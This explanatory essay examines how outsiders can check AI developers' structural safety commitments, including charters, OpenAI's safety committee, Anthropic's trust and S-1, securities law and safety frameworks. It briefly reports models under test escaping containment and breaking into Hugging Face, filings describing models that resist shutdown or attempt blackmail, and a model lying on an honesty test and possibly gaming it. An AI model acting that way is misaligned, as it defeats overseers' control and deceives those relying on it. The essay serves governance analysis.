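# How outsiders can check whether AI developers keep their structural safety commitments

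## What a structural safety commitment is and what it takes to check one

Companies that build the most capable AI systems make promises about safety. Some are about how the model behaves, for example that it will refuse to help with a biological weapon or will stay within the permissions a user gave it. Others are about how the company is run, for example that a trust will elect some of the directors, a committee can hold back a release, a fixed share of computing power will go to safety research, or an outside assessor may read the records. A *structural commitment* is a promise about who makes decisions, who can block them, what resources the company reserves, or who may inspect it.

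Members of the public can roughly test a model's promised behaviour by typing requests into it, but this won't show them whether a director objected to its launch. To check a structural commitment, an outsider needs evidence about the organisation, such as legal documents, published policies, company figures, release dates, testimony from people who worked there, and inspectors' reports.

Developers offer structural commitments because a company under pressure from investors and rivals can quietly drop an ordinary promise to be careful. A structural commitment gives somebody else the power to say no, which is supposed to help the promise survive that pressure. Most of the evidence about whether it does is inside the company.

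### The main levers

A *lever* is the concrete arrangement that puts the commitment into practice. The most basic one is board control, the right to appoint and remove directors. OpenAI's business is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints those directors and can remove them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects some of the board.

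An independent safety committee is a group, usually of directors, that reviews safety work and does not run the business. It can only advise unless it holds a release veto, which is the power to delay or stop the launch of a model. Reserved compute is a stated share of computing power that the company keeps for safety research.

Audit rights let outsiders examine systems or records. The most extensive form is an *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor with continuing access inside the company, comparable to that of its own risk staff. Protected reporting rules let employees raise safety concerns with managers or a regulator without losing their jobs or shares. A *safety framework*, a developer's published policy that ties dangerous capabilities to required safeguards or pauses, often combines several such measures.

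### Existence, use and effect

Outsiders can ask whether a mechanism is in place (existence), whether anyone uses it (use), and whether it changes what the company does (effect). A yes to one question does not imply a yes to the next, but readers can easily mistake a document that establishes existence for evidence of use and effect.

Other fields that check promises make similar divisions. In a report on human rights indicators, the United Nations (2011) asked whether a state has accepted an obligation, what policies it has carried out to meet it, and whether people enjoy the right. Under PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the American standard for auditing a company's internal controls over financial reporting, a financial auditor first tests a control's design by asking whether it would prevent or catch a serious error if competent people with the proper authority operated it as written. The auditor then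 tests whether people do operate it that way.

The same standard ranks the auditor's tests by how much evidence they ordinarily provide. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching them work, reading the records, and performing the control again to compare results. Asking alone is not enough to conclude that a control works. Much of what the public knows about the inner workings of AI companies comes from people's answers to questions, the weakest evidence in this ranking.

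OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can block releases, shows how quickly the evidence weakens from one question to the next. Its existence is about as well documented as that of any such body. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* announced that the committee, together with the full board, would have authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, two state attorneys general wrote conditions into the deal. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI provides for the nonprofit to keep control of the new corporation. A statement by Delaware's Attorney General, published by Delaware News (2025), described a committee of the nonprofit's board with power to require mitigations, up to halting a release, even where the applicable risk thresholds would permit the release. The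 membership is also public. The OpenAI Foundation has announced that Paul Christiano will join the committee, which is chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

An outsider can establish that the OpenAI committee has a veto, but not exactly what it covers. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, notes that OpenAI has not released the board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. The company also has not explained publicly which decisions count as "safety and security" decisions.

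The public took longer to learn whether the panel had used its powers. In a November 2025 Associated Press interview, which ran as The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, Kolter declined to say whether the panel had ever halted a release or required changes to one, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He later testified in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit brought by OpenAI's co-founder Elon Musk. Not For Private Gain quotes him as saying that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more data had held up releases on many other occasions. Court testimony deserves more weight than an interview because false testimony carries legal penalties. But it is still only his answer to a question, and the public does not know which models he meant, when the delays happened or why.

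The evidence that the committee affects the company's decisions is weaker still. Kolter also testified that the committee had met no pushback. That is equally consistent with management deferring to a committee with real authority and with the committee having asked only for delays management would have accepted anyway. To tell the two apart, outsiders would want a case where the committee stopped a release the company was set on, with some record of what would have happened otherwise.

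OpenAI withheld its model GPT-6.1 Astra from the public in September 2026, which may have been a case of the committee using its veto. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation. The report does not mention the committee, and the outcome would be the same whether the committee vetoed the release or management made an ordinary decision to withhold the model.

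Another question, which auditors would call one of design, is whether the committee's powers cover failures that happen before launch. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The committee can veto releases, but these models had not been released. Its wider mandate, to oversee safety practices in development as well as deployment, may cover that kind of testing. However, Not For Private Gain points out that outsiders do not know whether anyone had told the committee about earlier containment failures.

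The table below applies the same three questions to all six levers. "Public" means the lever leaves a *public trace*, a record anyone can find, such as a filing or a dated policy. "Inside only" means the company holds the evidence. "Proxy" means outsiders see only something that stands in for the fact. The marks are judgements about the usual case at large developers, and a lawsuit can quickly change one, as happened with Kolter's testimony. Two of the less obvious marks rest on Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* lists compute allocation and governance records among the non-public information an auditor would need, and notes that contracts between developers and outside assessors are rarely visible.

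| Lever | Existence | Use | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board control | Public: charters, filings | Public: appointments and removals | Proxy: company decisions after the board changes |
| Independent safety committee | Public: mandate, membership | Inside only: agendas, minutes | Proxy: changes in published safety practice |
| Release veto | Public: agreements with regulators | Inside only: requests and refusals | Proxy: late or cancelled launches |
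| Reserved compute | Proxy: a pledge, standing in for an allocation | Inside only: usage logs | Proxy: published safety research |
| Audit rights | Inside only: contract terms | Proxy: published assessments, minus any held back | Inside only: what the company changed afterwards |
| Protected reporting | Public: written policy, statute | Inside only: reports that staff file | Proxy: departures, open complaints |

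The last column has no "public" entries because a lever's effect depends on what the company would have done without it, and no filed document records that.

### How much an indicator is worth

Outsiders therefore work mostly with indicators. An *indicator* is an observation that is more likely if a company keeps its commitment than if it does not. A *proxy* is an indicator that stands in for a fact outsiders cannot observe directly. The *likelihood ratio* measures how strong an indicator is. It is the chance of seeing the observation if the company keeps its commitment, divided by the chance of seeing it if the company does not. An observation with a ratio of 1 provides no evidence either way, even if it looks impressive.

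Multiplying the prior odds that the company is keeping its promise by this ratio gives the updated odds. In an example with invented numbers, an outsider has no idea whether the company is keeping its promise, so the prior is 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. The company then puts up a web page describing its safety committee. Pages like this exist at 90% of companies that keep such a promise and 60% of companies that break it. The ratio is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, so the odds become 1.5 to 1, and the outsider's probability that the company is keeping its promise rises to 1.5 / 2.5, or 60%.

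Some evidence costs the developer money to produce, such as a documented case of the committee delaying a lucrative launch. If 60% of developers that keep their commitments can show such a case and 10% of those that break them can, the likelihood ratio is 6. Starting from even odds, seeing this evidence raises the odds that a developer keeps its commitment to 6 to 1, which is a rise in probability from 50% to 86%.

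Counting companies gives the same result. Out of 100 companies, 50 keep the promise and 50 break it. The web page exists at 45 keepers and 30 breakers, so 45 of the 75 companies with a page are keepers. Only 30 keepers and 5 breakers have the documented delay, so 30 of the 35 companies with a delay are keepers. Fewer keepers can show a delay than a page, but the delay is better evidence because so few breakers can show one.

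A missing sign is also evidence. If the web page is absent, the company is among the 5 keepers and 20 breakers without one, and belief that it is a keeper falls from 50% to 20%. That is a drop of thirty points, while finding the page raised belief by only ten. The absence of a sign that is easy to produce is usually stronger evidence than its presence. A missing delay lowers belief less, to about 31%, since many honest companies would have no delay to show.

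Several weak signs can add up to strong evidence if they are independent. Five independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of about 7.6, which would raise belief from 50% to 88%. But a charter, a committee page, a press release, a blog post and a named chair may all come from one decision by one communications team. If a company that produces one of them would produce all five, the five together are no stronger evidence than the first, and belief stays at 60%.

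A costly signal helps outsiders distinguish sincere senders from insincere ones when it costs the sincere ones less. The classic example comes from Spence (1973), *Job Market Signaling*. An employer cannot tell from an interview how productive an applicant will be, so applicants use education to signal it. As Spence explained to Big Think, an effective signal is one that people with a high-quality product can send more cheaply than people with a low-quality one. If a safety measure costs a sincere company and an insincere one the same, and both gain the same from being believed, both will adopt it or neither will, so outsiders cannot tell them apart by the expense alone.

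CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorts costly signals in AI into four types. A company can tie its hands with a public commitment it would be embarrassed to break, such as a pledge to test its models. It can sink costs at the start, for instance by building testing facilities. It can take on instalments, which are costs that fall due later, such as continuing verification. Or it can accept reducible costs, which its later conduct may lower, as with investment in models that are easier to interpret. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), an international relations paper, added the last two types to the older pair. In its experiments, each type could improve credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

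*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about states rather than companies, defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe will be upheld. People can believe a promise that the other side is breaking, so experiments on credibility show what persuades people, not whether the promise is being kept. The same paper distinguishes costly signals from *foreclosure guarantees*, which are actions that make breaking the promise difficult or impossible. For companies, a veto held by someone the chief executive cannot remove comes closer to foreclosure than any announcement does. An outsider assessing such a veto has to guess less about motives but read the legal text much more closely.

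### When the company knows the indicator

The ratios in the invented example hold only while nobody tries to manipulate them. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure loses its value once people are rewarded for hitting it. Suppose journalists and regulators come to treat a delayed launch as the mark of a sincere company. A company that ignores its committee can then announce a safety delay for a model that was already running late. If half of all breakers learn to do this, 30 keepers and 25 breakers will announce safety delays. The ratio drops from 6 to 1.2, and the same announcement that once justified 86% confidence that a company is a keeper now justifies 55%.

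Under PCAOB rules, auditors should vary their tests from year to year so that the company cannot predict them. Brundage and colleagues also want the criteria for AI audits to be protected against gaming. An outsider with only public material is less able to run unpredictable checks, because the company decides most of what becomes public.

Goodhart's law suggests a company that games its critics on purpose, but *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) describes how the same gap can open without any plan to deceive. Meyer and Rowan argue that society comes to expect a proper organisation to have certain offices, departments and procedures. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival, whether or not they do the job. For example, as safety becomes a public issue, organisations take on the professions and programmes associated with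 it. But following the approved form often conflicts with getting the work done, so the organisation keeps the formal structure and lets its daily work diverge from it. Meyer and Rowan call this decoupling, and add that decoupled organisations tend to replace inspection and evaluation with "a logic of confidence and good faith".

This half-century-old theory is about organisations in general, and it does not show that any AI company has decoupled its safety committee from its release decisions. It does give a reason to expect evidence of existence to become less informative over time. When few developers had a safety committee, having one was some evidence about the developer. Once every serious developer is expected to have one, those that break their commitments will have one as well as those that keep them, and the ratio will move towards 1. The theory also suggests checking whether a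 company allows inspection. If decoupled organisations avoid inspection, then a company that lets inspectors compare its organisation chart with the work it does is providing evidence that a decoupled company would find hard to provide.

Outsiders can also look at conduct that a company did not stage for an audience. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) calls such signals "natural", because they come from organisations going about their business, and proposes judging trustworthiness from more than explicit promises. Staffing is one such signal. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI's nonprofit had hired people for grantmaking and general operations, but found no public evidence of anyone employed to support its oversight of the company, even though the safety committee consists of part-time board members. A decoupled committee would look like that from outside, but so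 would a committee with unannounced staff. Now that critics have said they watch staffing, a single well-publicised hire would be weaker evidence than before.

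## Charters, board rosters and securities filings

Board control generates more documents than any other lever. A company must file its charter with the state where it incorporates, and anyone can order a copy. To sell shares on an American exchange, it must also file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. Readers who know which clauses to look for can usually tell from these documents whether a particular right exists.

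### How to read a charter for power

A charter, which Delaware law calls a certificate of incorporation, creates a company and fixes the rights of its shares. Most of it is boilerplate. The clauses on electing and removing directors are worth reading first, because directors hire and fire the chief executive and approve the largest decisions. A body that can elect a director but not remove one must wait for the term to end to correct a mistake. The number of seats it can fill also matters, because a minority of directors can ask questions and argue but cannot decide anything alone.

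An outsider can then read the amendment clause to see who can remove a safety body's rights. If a simple majority of stockholders can delete those rights, they last only as long as the majority supports them. A stronger charter requires the safety body's consent. In Delaware, the board must propose a charter amendment before stockholders can vote on it, so whoever controls the board can usually prevent a vote.

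Overrides are harder to find, because a company can put them in a document it does not have to file, such as a trust agreement or a contract with investors. Rights can also lapse on a set date or when particular people leave. It is also worth checking what happens when a seat is empty or a vote is tied, because at Anthropic this determined who had the final say on the board.

### Anthropic's trust and the board it elects

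In 2023, Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described an independent body of five people who could select and remove a growing portion of the board, and ultimately a majority. The outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement gave the same outline in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust was due to gain this power over a majority of the board by 2027, four years after it began, according to a critical essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*.

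The main concern in the essay was a failsafe, mentioned in Anthropic's account, that would let a large enough majority of stockholders change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell how large that majority had to be. If a few large investors could reach it together, the trustees would keep their power only as long as those investors allowed it.

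The charter turned out to be more protective than the critics had feared. A clause-by-clause reading on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, found that the trust's special stock, Class T, lasts until the trust chooses to convert it, and that Anthropic cannot remove the holder's powers while the stock exists. Anthropic also had to give the trust five days' warning before any transfer of stock carrying at least half the votes. The writer at first suspected a loophole in the amendment clause, but then decided that another clause closed it.

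A later pseudonymous post, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), reached much the same result after Anthropic amended its charter in 2026. It found no clause that would let other stockholders override the trust. Converting the Class T stock required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several share classes. From this, loops inferred that any way of dismantling the trust must be in the trust agreement, which is still private.

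An earlier version of the charter limited the trust's majority in a different way. Certain matters, listed in a secret agreement, needed approval from either 61% of the directors or the one director elected by the preferred investors. A trust that elected three of five directors would have had 60% of the board, and four of seven is 57%, so its directors could not have acted on those matters without another director's support. By October 2026 the charter no longer contained the 61% rule, although loops suspected that a private agreement with investors still gave their director some powers.

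The roster of directors showed how far the trust had used its rights. In 2024 Anthropic's website named four directors: Dario Amodei, the chief executive, Daniela Amodei, the president, Yasmin Razavi and Jay Kreps. An update to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* listed the same four directors and three trustees instead of the planned five. Jason Matheny had left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts of interest with the RAND Corporation's policy work, and Paul Christiano had left in April 2024 for a post at the U.S. AI Safety Institute.

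By 7 October 2026 the board had seven seats. Common stockholders elected the Amodeis, preferred stockholders elected Razavi, and the trust had the right to elect four directors. According to loops, the trust had filled three of its seats, with Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former White House official Chris Liddell and Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan, and the fourth was vacant.

Anthropic had therefore kept to its 2023 timetable, since the trust held the right to a majority before 2027. But the board had three trust directors and three stockholder directors, and the charter gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, the deciding vote in a tie. If the two groups had opposed each other that week, Amodei's side would have won. To work this out, an outsider would have needed the roster, which showed that the trust had only three directors for its four seats, and the charter's tie-break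 clause.

### What the prospectus added

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic made public its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. The statement described five classes of stock.

| Class | Holder | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and other ordinary stockholders | One per share |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
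| F | A company that seven co-founders own, called Founder LLC, which holds the single share | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not elect |
| N | Mainly strategic business partners | None, except where the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of a majority of the board's authorised seats |

Anthropic's draft filings show that the founders' share was a late addition. The SEC lets a company submit drafts confidentially, but the company must publish all of them at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains. Outsiders could therefore compare seven versions. According to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), the first had no founder share and left control with the trust. A later draft added Class F, a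 change that the final prospectus alone would not have shown. The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* had reported in September that the company was asking stockholders to approve the new share.

With the two special shares in place, the trust picks four directors and the founders can pick the other three. Public investors cannot elect anyone against the founders' wishes. The founders hold more than 50.1% of the vote because they also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, based on the prospectus at pricing, reports that those shares give each founder a further 1.6% of the total vote, which brings the seven founders to about 61%.

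A majority of Founder LLC's seven members decides how it votes its share, so any four can direct the vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If the founders deadlock, the LLC votes its share in proportion to the other stockholders' votes.

The trust's powers also have limits. It cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. It would have to work through the directors it elects, and replace them if they refused. Class T also has no vote on ordinary stockholder business such as a merger. The trust still has an indirect say in mergers, because Delaware law requires the board to approve a merger before stockholders vote, and the trust elects most of the board.

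A more serious limit is that the founders can overrule the trust if employees join them, a conclusion Zvi Mowshowitz drew from a close reading of the S-1 in his newsletter, thezvi. Employees get their say through Class E stock, which the company issues almost entirely in proportion to the shares that staff have pledged to charity, so those who have pledged the most stock have the most influence. Critics of the 2023 failsafe had worried about Amazon and Google, but both now receive Class N stock, which has almost no votes, and the people who could override the trust are inside the company.

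How well the trust's majority protects safety therefore depends partly on the staff. The trust can prevail over the founders if much of the staff agrees with it or stays neutral. It would probably lose if the founders and staff both wanted to release a model that the trustees thought was dangerous, which may be when an outside check matters most. But founders who wanted to drop a safety commitment for money would also need employees' support, and many of those employees joined because of the commitment.

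The founders' control has no expiry date, but it can lapse. If fewer than three founders remain in the LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the company redeems Class F and Class E without payment, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The whole process takes about eighteen months. Three founders are enough to keep the share in place, and two of those three could direct it, so control can be much more concentrated than "seven co-founders" implies.

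Once Class E is gone, the founders and employees lose the votes that let them overrule the trust, which would then be at its strongest. The board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. A buyer who acquired most of the votes could then replace only about a third of the directors in any one year. According to the same report, if Class T ended up with someone who does not share the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions.

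None of this changed before the shares began trading on 19 November. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) describes the same 50.1% founder share and a trust that elects four of seven directors.

Outsiders could also learn from the filings about directors' financial interests, which a web page would probably have left out. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, but the directors they elect may have one. Hastings holds 9,410 shares in the form of stock units, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million more in the offering, according to Financial Express. Liddell's proposed purchase was $3 million. These interests are lawful and public, but they mean that the board's majority can't accurately be described as "financially disinterested".

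Liddell and Narasimhan, who owe their seats to the trust, also make up the board's safety and risk committee. Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to choose board candidates, but it exempts a company that one holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's majority, and it used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, KSL reports. The trust was meant to keep the board independent of management, but its majority allowed an executive to help choose board candidates.

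### OpenAI's foundation and its undertakings

The OpenAI Foundation's power over directors is simpler than the Anthropic trust's because it covers every seat on the company's board. Before the 2025 restructuring, a nonprofit board controlled the business directly, and that board's history shows that a clear legal right can have little effect in practice.

In November 2023 that board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, as Fortune (2026) recounts, and the board gave way. Altman was back in five days, and two of the three directors who had fired him resigned, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. The directors had the power to dismiss him but could not uphold the dismissal when staff who held valuable equity opposed it. Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors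 at the time that the same thing could not happen there. Yet if Mowshowitz is right about the override, Anthropic's founders and staff can now use a vote to do something like what OpenAI's staff did by threatening to quit.

OpenAI's 2025 undertakings to the attorneys general of Delaware and California include several promises besides the safety committee's power to halt a release. Under the Delaware terms, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions. The committee's chair must sit on the foundation's board but not the company's, though the chair may attend the company's board meetings and receive the information its directors get. OpenAI must also give the attorney general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

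One of the Delaware terms is unusually easy to check because it has a deadline. By late October 2026, a year after the restructuring, at least two of the foundation's directors had to be people who did not also sit on the company's board. Outsiders can check this by comparing the two published rosters. Christiano would count towards the two if he sits on the foundation's board and not the company's. But the requirement is weak because all the other directors can serve on both boards. Those who do are supervising themselves, and a foundation board made up mostly of such people is unlikely to use its power to remove them.

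A prospectus would be the natural place to learn more, including what the board resolution on the committee's authority contains. In June 2026, Axios expected OpenAI to make its own S-1 public before Anthropic priced its shares (*Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, 2026). The filing would have to describe the foundation's rights and should reveal any exceptions to them. Investors could sue over mistakes in it.

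### Who can go to court

Members of the public can't enforce most of these written promises themselves. OpenAI made its undertakings to the two attorneys general, and either can sue the company for breaking them. A researcher or customer who spots a breach can write to the attorney general's office, but charity law generally leaves the decision to sue with the attorney general, so enforcement depends on the priorities of two elected officials.

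In Delaware, stockholders of a public benefit corporation can sue directors for failing to balance profit against the company's stated purpose. They must hold at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing greatly lowered this threshold. The offer price valued its outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion, so a 2% stake would have cost around $22 billion. Many pension funds and some charities could afford $2 million, which buys about 24,100 shares at $83 each.

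Winning such a case would be hard. The law protects directors who made an informed decision without a conflict of interest, unless no person of sound judgement could have approved it. The people the purpose is meant to benefit, in Anthropic's case humanity, cannot sue unless they also own stock in the company. A suit is more useful against a board that ignored its purpose altogether than as a way to contest a particular release.

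Under another clause of the trust agreement, Anthropic can enforce the trust's terms, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. But a stockholder who has not seen the agreement would find it hard to notice a breach.

Investors sue quickly when their own votes are at stake. On 21 October 2026 Meta announced an issue of nonvoting stock that would help preserve Mark Zuckerberg's control, and a stockholder challenged it in Delaware's Court of Chancery the following Tuesday, according to The Legal 500. Founder control leads to lawsuits because it affects the price of other investors' shares, whereas a safety committee that has stopped meeting might not affect the price until something goes wrong.

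### What securities law adds

Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement, when it took effect, misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably think it important. The company is liable even for an honest mistake, but directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing they investigated with reasonable care. A false account of who elects Anthropic's board would surely count as material.

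Anthropic's S-1 is better evidence than its 2023 web page, even where the two agree, because bankers and lawyers with money at risk had a reason to check the description of each share class. But the SEC did not vouch for the filing, and the cover carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged the document's accuracy. SEC staff read the drafts and send questions, and the company decides how to revise.

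Questions from SEC staff can be effective when they concern money. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* tracked a table of contractual obligations that stayed blank through five confidential amendments and the first public filing, until an amendment on 2 November filled it in. The article cautions that not every such change comes from an SEC comment, and the staff's letters become public only later. No rule requires a company to include a table of safety obligations, so the filing had no blank safety table to prompt a question.

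Wording also affects how much a statement guarantees. Anthropic writes that the trust "generally has the authority" to elect the Class T directors and is "intended to operate" as an independent body. "Generally" leaves room for exceptions elsewhere, and the override Mowshowitz found may be one. "Intended" describes a purpose, which a company can sincerely hold without achieving. The trust's majority is a majority of "authorized" directors, meaning board seats, whether filled or vacant. Each of these words is a reason to check the underlying clause.

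After a company lists, American law requires it to file quarterly and annual reports and to report certain events within four business days, including charter amendments and the arrival or departure of a director. The law does not require the company to correct every old statement that later events make outdated. If a director resigns over a disagreement about how the company operates, the company must describe the disagreement and file any letter the director wrote about it. This disclosure rule does not cover the trustees who elect the directors. It could still provide valuable evidence about safety, for example if a director resigned after objecting to a launch.

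Securities law also compensates investors only for losses, which limits its use against a company that profits from breaking a safety commitment. If a company quietly ignored its safety committee, released a model early and profited greatly, its share price would rise, and buyers misled by the prospectus would have no losses to claim. The SEC could still bring a case, but private suits, which provide much of the deterrence, would mostly come after a disaster.

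General promises about conduct are even harder to enforce. Mowshowitz read the S-1 as committing Anthropic to use embedded evaluators whatever other companies did, but to slow development only if the rest of the industry did too. On the day the shares listed, Dario Amodei said that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, and would not give in to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The two positions are compatible, since a company can take longer over one model without calling for a general slowdown. But Amodei gave no threshold or date, and American courts tend to treat statements that vague as optimism that no reasonable investor would rely on.

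### Why a long list of risks proves little

Anthropic's 335-page S-1 has 93 pages of risks according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and about 94 according to IBTimes Australia. These pages describe models that resist shutdown or attempt blackmail, catastrophic or existential risks to humanity, and damage that might be too large for the insurance industry to cover.

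Candour about risks in a securities filing is very weak evidence that a company takes safety seriously, because the law gives any company a reason to list many risks. A company may be sued if a risk it left out comes true, but listing too many does it little harm. Jay Ritter, an expert on new listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Careful and careless companies hire the same law firms and would produce similar risk disclosures, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

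In its filing, Anthropic acknowledges that new models could develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them in time. This admission deserves weight because it bears directly on whether a safety framework can work, and a company would prefer not to make it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that Anthropic also warns in the filing that its governance structure may lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests. Investors who bought after that warning will find it harder to complain if a safety delay costs them money. The warning therefore makes the commitment a little easier to keep, though it does not show that anyone will keep it.

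Readers should also check whether risks that a filing describes as possible have already happened. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let investors in Alphabet and in Facebook (now Meta) proceed with claims that the companies had presented problems with their handling of users' data as mere possibilities when they already knew of real ones. If an AI developer's filing says "our models may take harmful actions," readers can compare that statement with the company's own incident reports.

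The filing appears to give no figure for safety spending, though such a figure would tell readers more than any warning. Press accounts of the September draft found none. The accounts of the public version in IBTimes Australia and The Legal 500 give none either, though they cover revenue, losses and even revenue per employee. Accounting rules require a company to report its total research and development spending, but not to list safety spending separately.

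### Companies without a safety body in the charter

Most of Anthropic's listed competitors have nothing like Class T. Microsoft gives each share one vote. Alphabet and Meta have a second class of stock with ten votes a share, which keeps control with their founders. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, concentrated power in Musk when it listed in June 2026, as The Straits Times notes. None of these companies has a body outside the stockholders that chooses directors for the sake of safety.

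A company may have a safety committee it never mentions, but a special class of voting stock for enforcing safety commitments has to be in the charter to exist. An outsider who finds no such class in Alphabet's charter can conclude that Alphabet has no such safeguard, and can examine its published policies and its managers' conduct instead.

xAI's history shows that public documents help only if people read them. Musk founded it in Nevada as a benefit corporation, the state's version of the form that Anthropic uses, and it gave up that status in 2024. The state's records showed the change, but the press did not report it until the following year. Anyone who relied on the company's early description of itself would have credited it with a legal duty that it no longer had.

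### Whether anyone has used the right

Charters and filings record when Anthropic's trust uses its power to elect directors, as it did when Hastings joined the board. They contain almost nothing about the rest of the trust's power, because most of that works without a formal act. For example, trustees might warn a director that they will not re-elect him, and he might then vote against a launch, but the next filing would show only that he was still on the board.

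Board rosters can't show whether a trust that keeps all its directors for ten years is satisfied with them or is deferring to the chief executive. Even a removal might look like an ordinary resignation, unless the director left over a disagreement and the company reported the disagreement.

Most of the evidence that would distinguish these cases is in meeting minutes. A stockholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing, can ask a Delaware company for its board and committee minutes, but must already have some evidence of wrongdoing and may have to keep the contents confidential. The trust's own minutes are harder to get, since it is a separate body with no duty to file anything. A listed company must publish how many times its audit committee met each year, but no rule requires the same for a safety committee, even though the number of meetings is the simplest measure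 of whether the committee is used.

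## Published safety policies and the studies that score companies against them

The charter sets out who chooses a company's directors, but the rules for deciding whether a model is too dangerous to train or release are usually in the company's safety framework, which anyone can read online. The company can change the framework much more easily than the charter, because it doesn't need a stockholder vote or a state filing.

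At a 2024 summit in Seoul, leading developers each promised governments that they would publish a safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, counted twelve companies that had done so and six that had not, including the French developer Mistral. Anyone can check in a few minutes whether a framework exists, but whether outsiders can check that the company follows it depends on how the company wrote it.

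### What makes a promise checkable

Outsiders can check a promise if it specifies which person or committee must act, by what date, what measurable observation triggers the duty, and what the company must then do, such as stop training. If any of these is missing, the company can usually argue afterwards that it kept its word.

In August 2025 xAI published a framework that set an unusually clear limit. It would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, as Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding. Outsiders could spot the problem because xAI had published a number, but xAI could defend itself this way because it had not specified which models the limit covered.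 A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, lied 49% of the time. That result alone can't show whether xAI made the model more honest or only better at the test, though Goodhart's law would predict a score just under the limit.

Outsiders can sometimes supply a number that a company left out. Google's framework calls for new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance", but sets no threshold. In February 2026 Google updated the Deep Think mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated mode scored 84.6% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, which is a material increase by any ordinary reading. The Midas Project, the watchdog group that published Gallagher's article, asked Google for the new evaluations. Google first replied that the old ones still applied, and later that it had run additional ones.

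Most frameworks have looser triggers than xAI's. Stelling and colleagues scored eight of the twelve companies at 10% or less for measurable risk thresholds, because their frameworks used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining them. Few frameworks give dates, though the South Korean company Naver promises to evaluate its models every three months or whenever performance rises sixfold.

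A clause in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, is a good candidate for rewriting. It applies when Anthropic is clearly ahead of its competitors in building a "highly capable" model. Anthropic promises to require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to "delay AI development and deployment as needed to achieve this", until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

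This clause specifies a consequence and part of a trigger. The policy defines a highly capable model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. But the clause has no dates, does not name who decides that Anthropic is ahead, and leaves "significant lead" undefined. The delay ends when the company changes its mind, so outsiders might never learn that it had begun.

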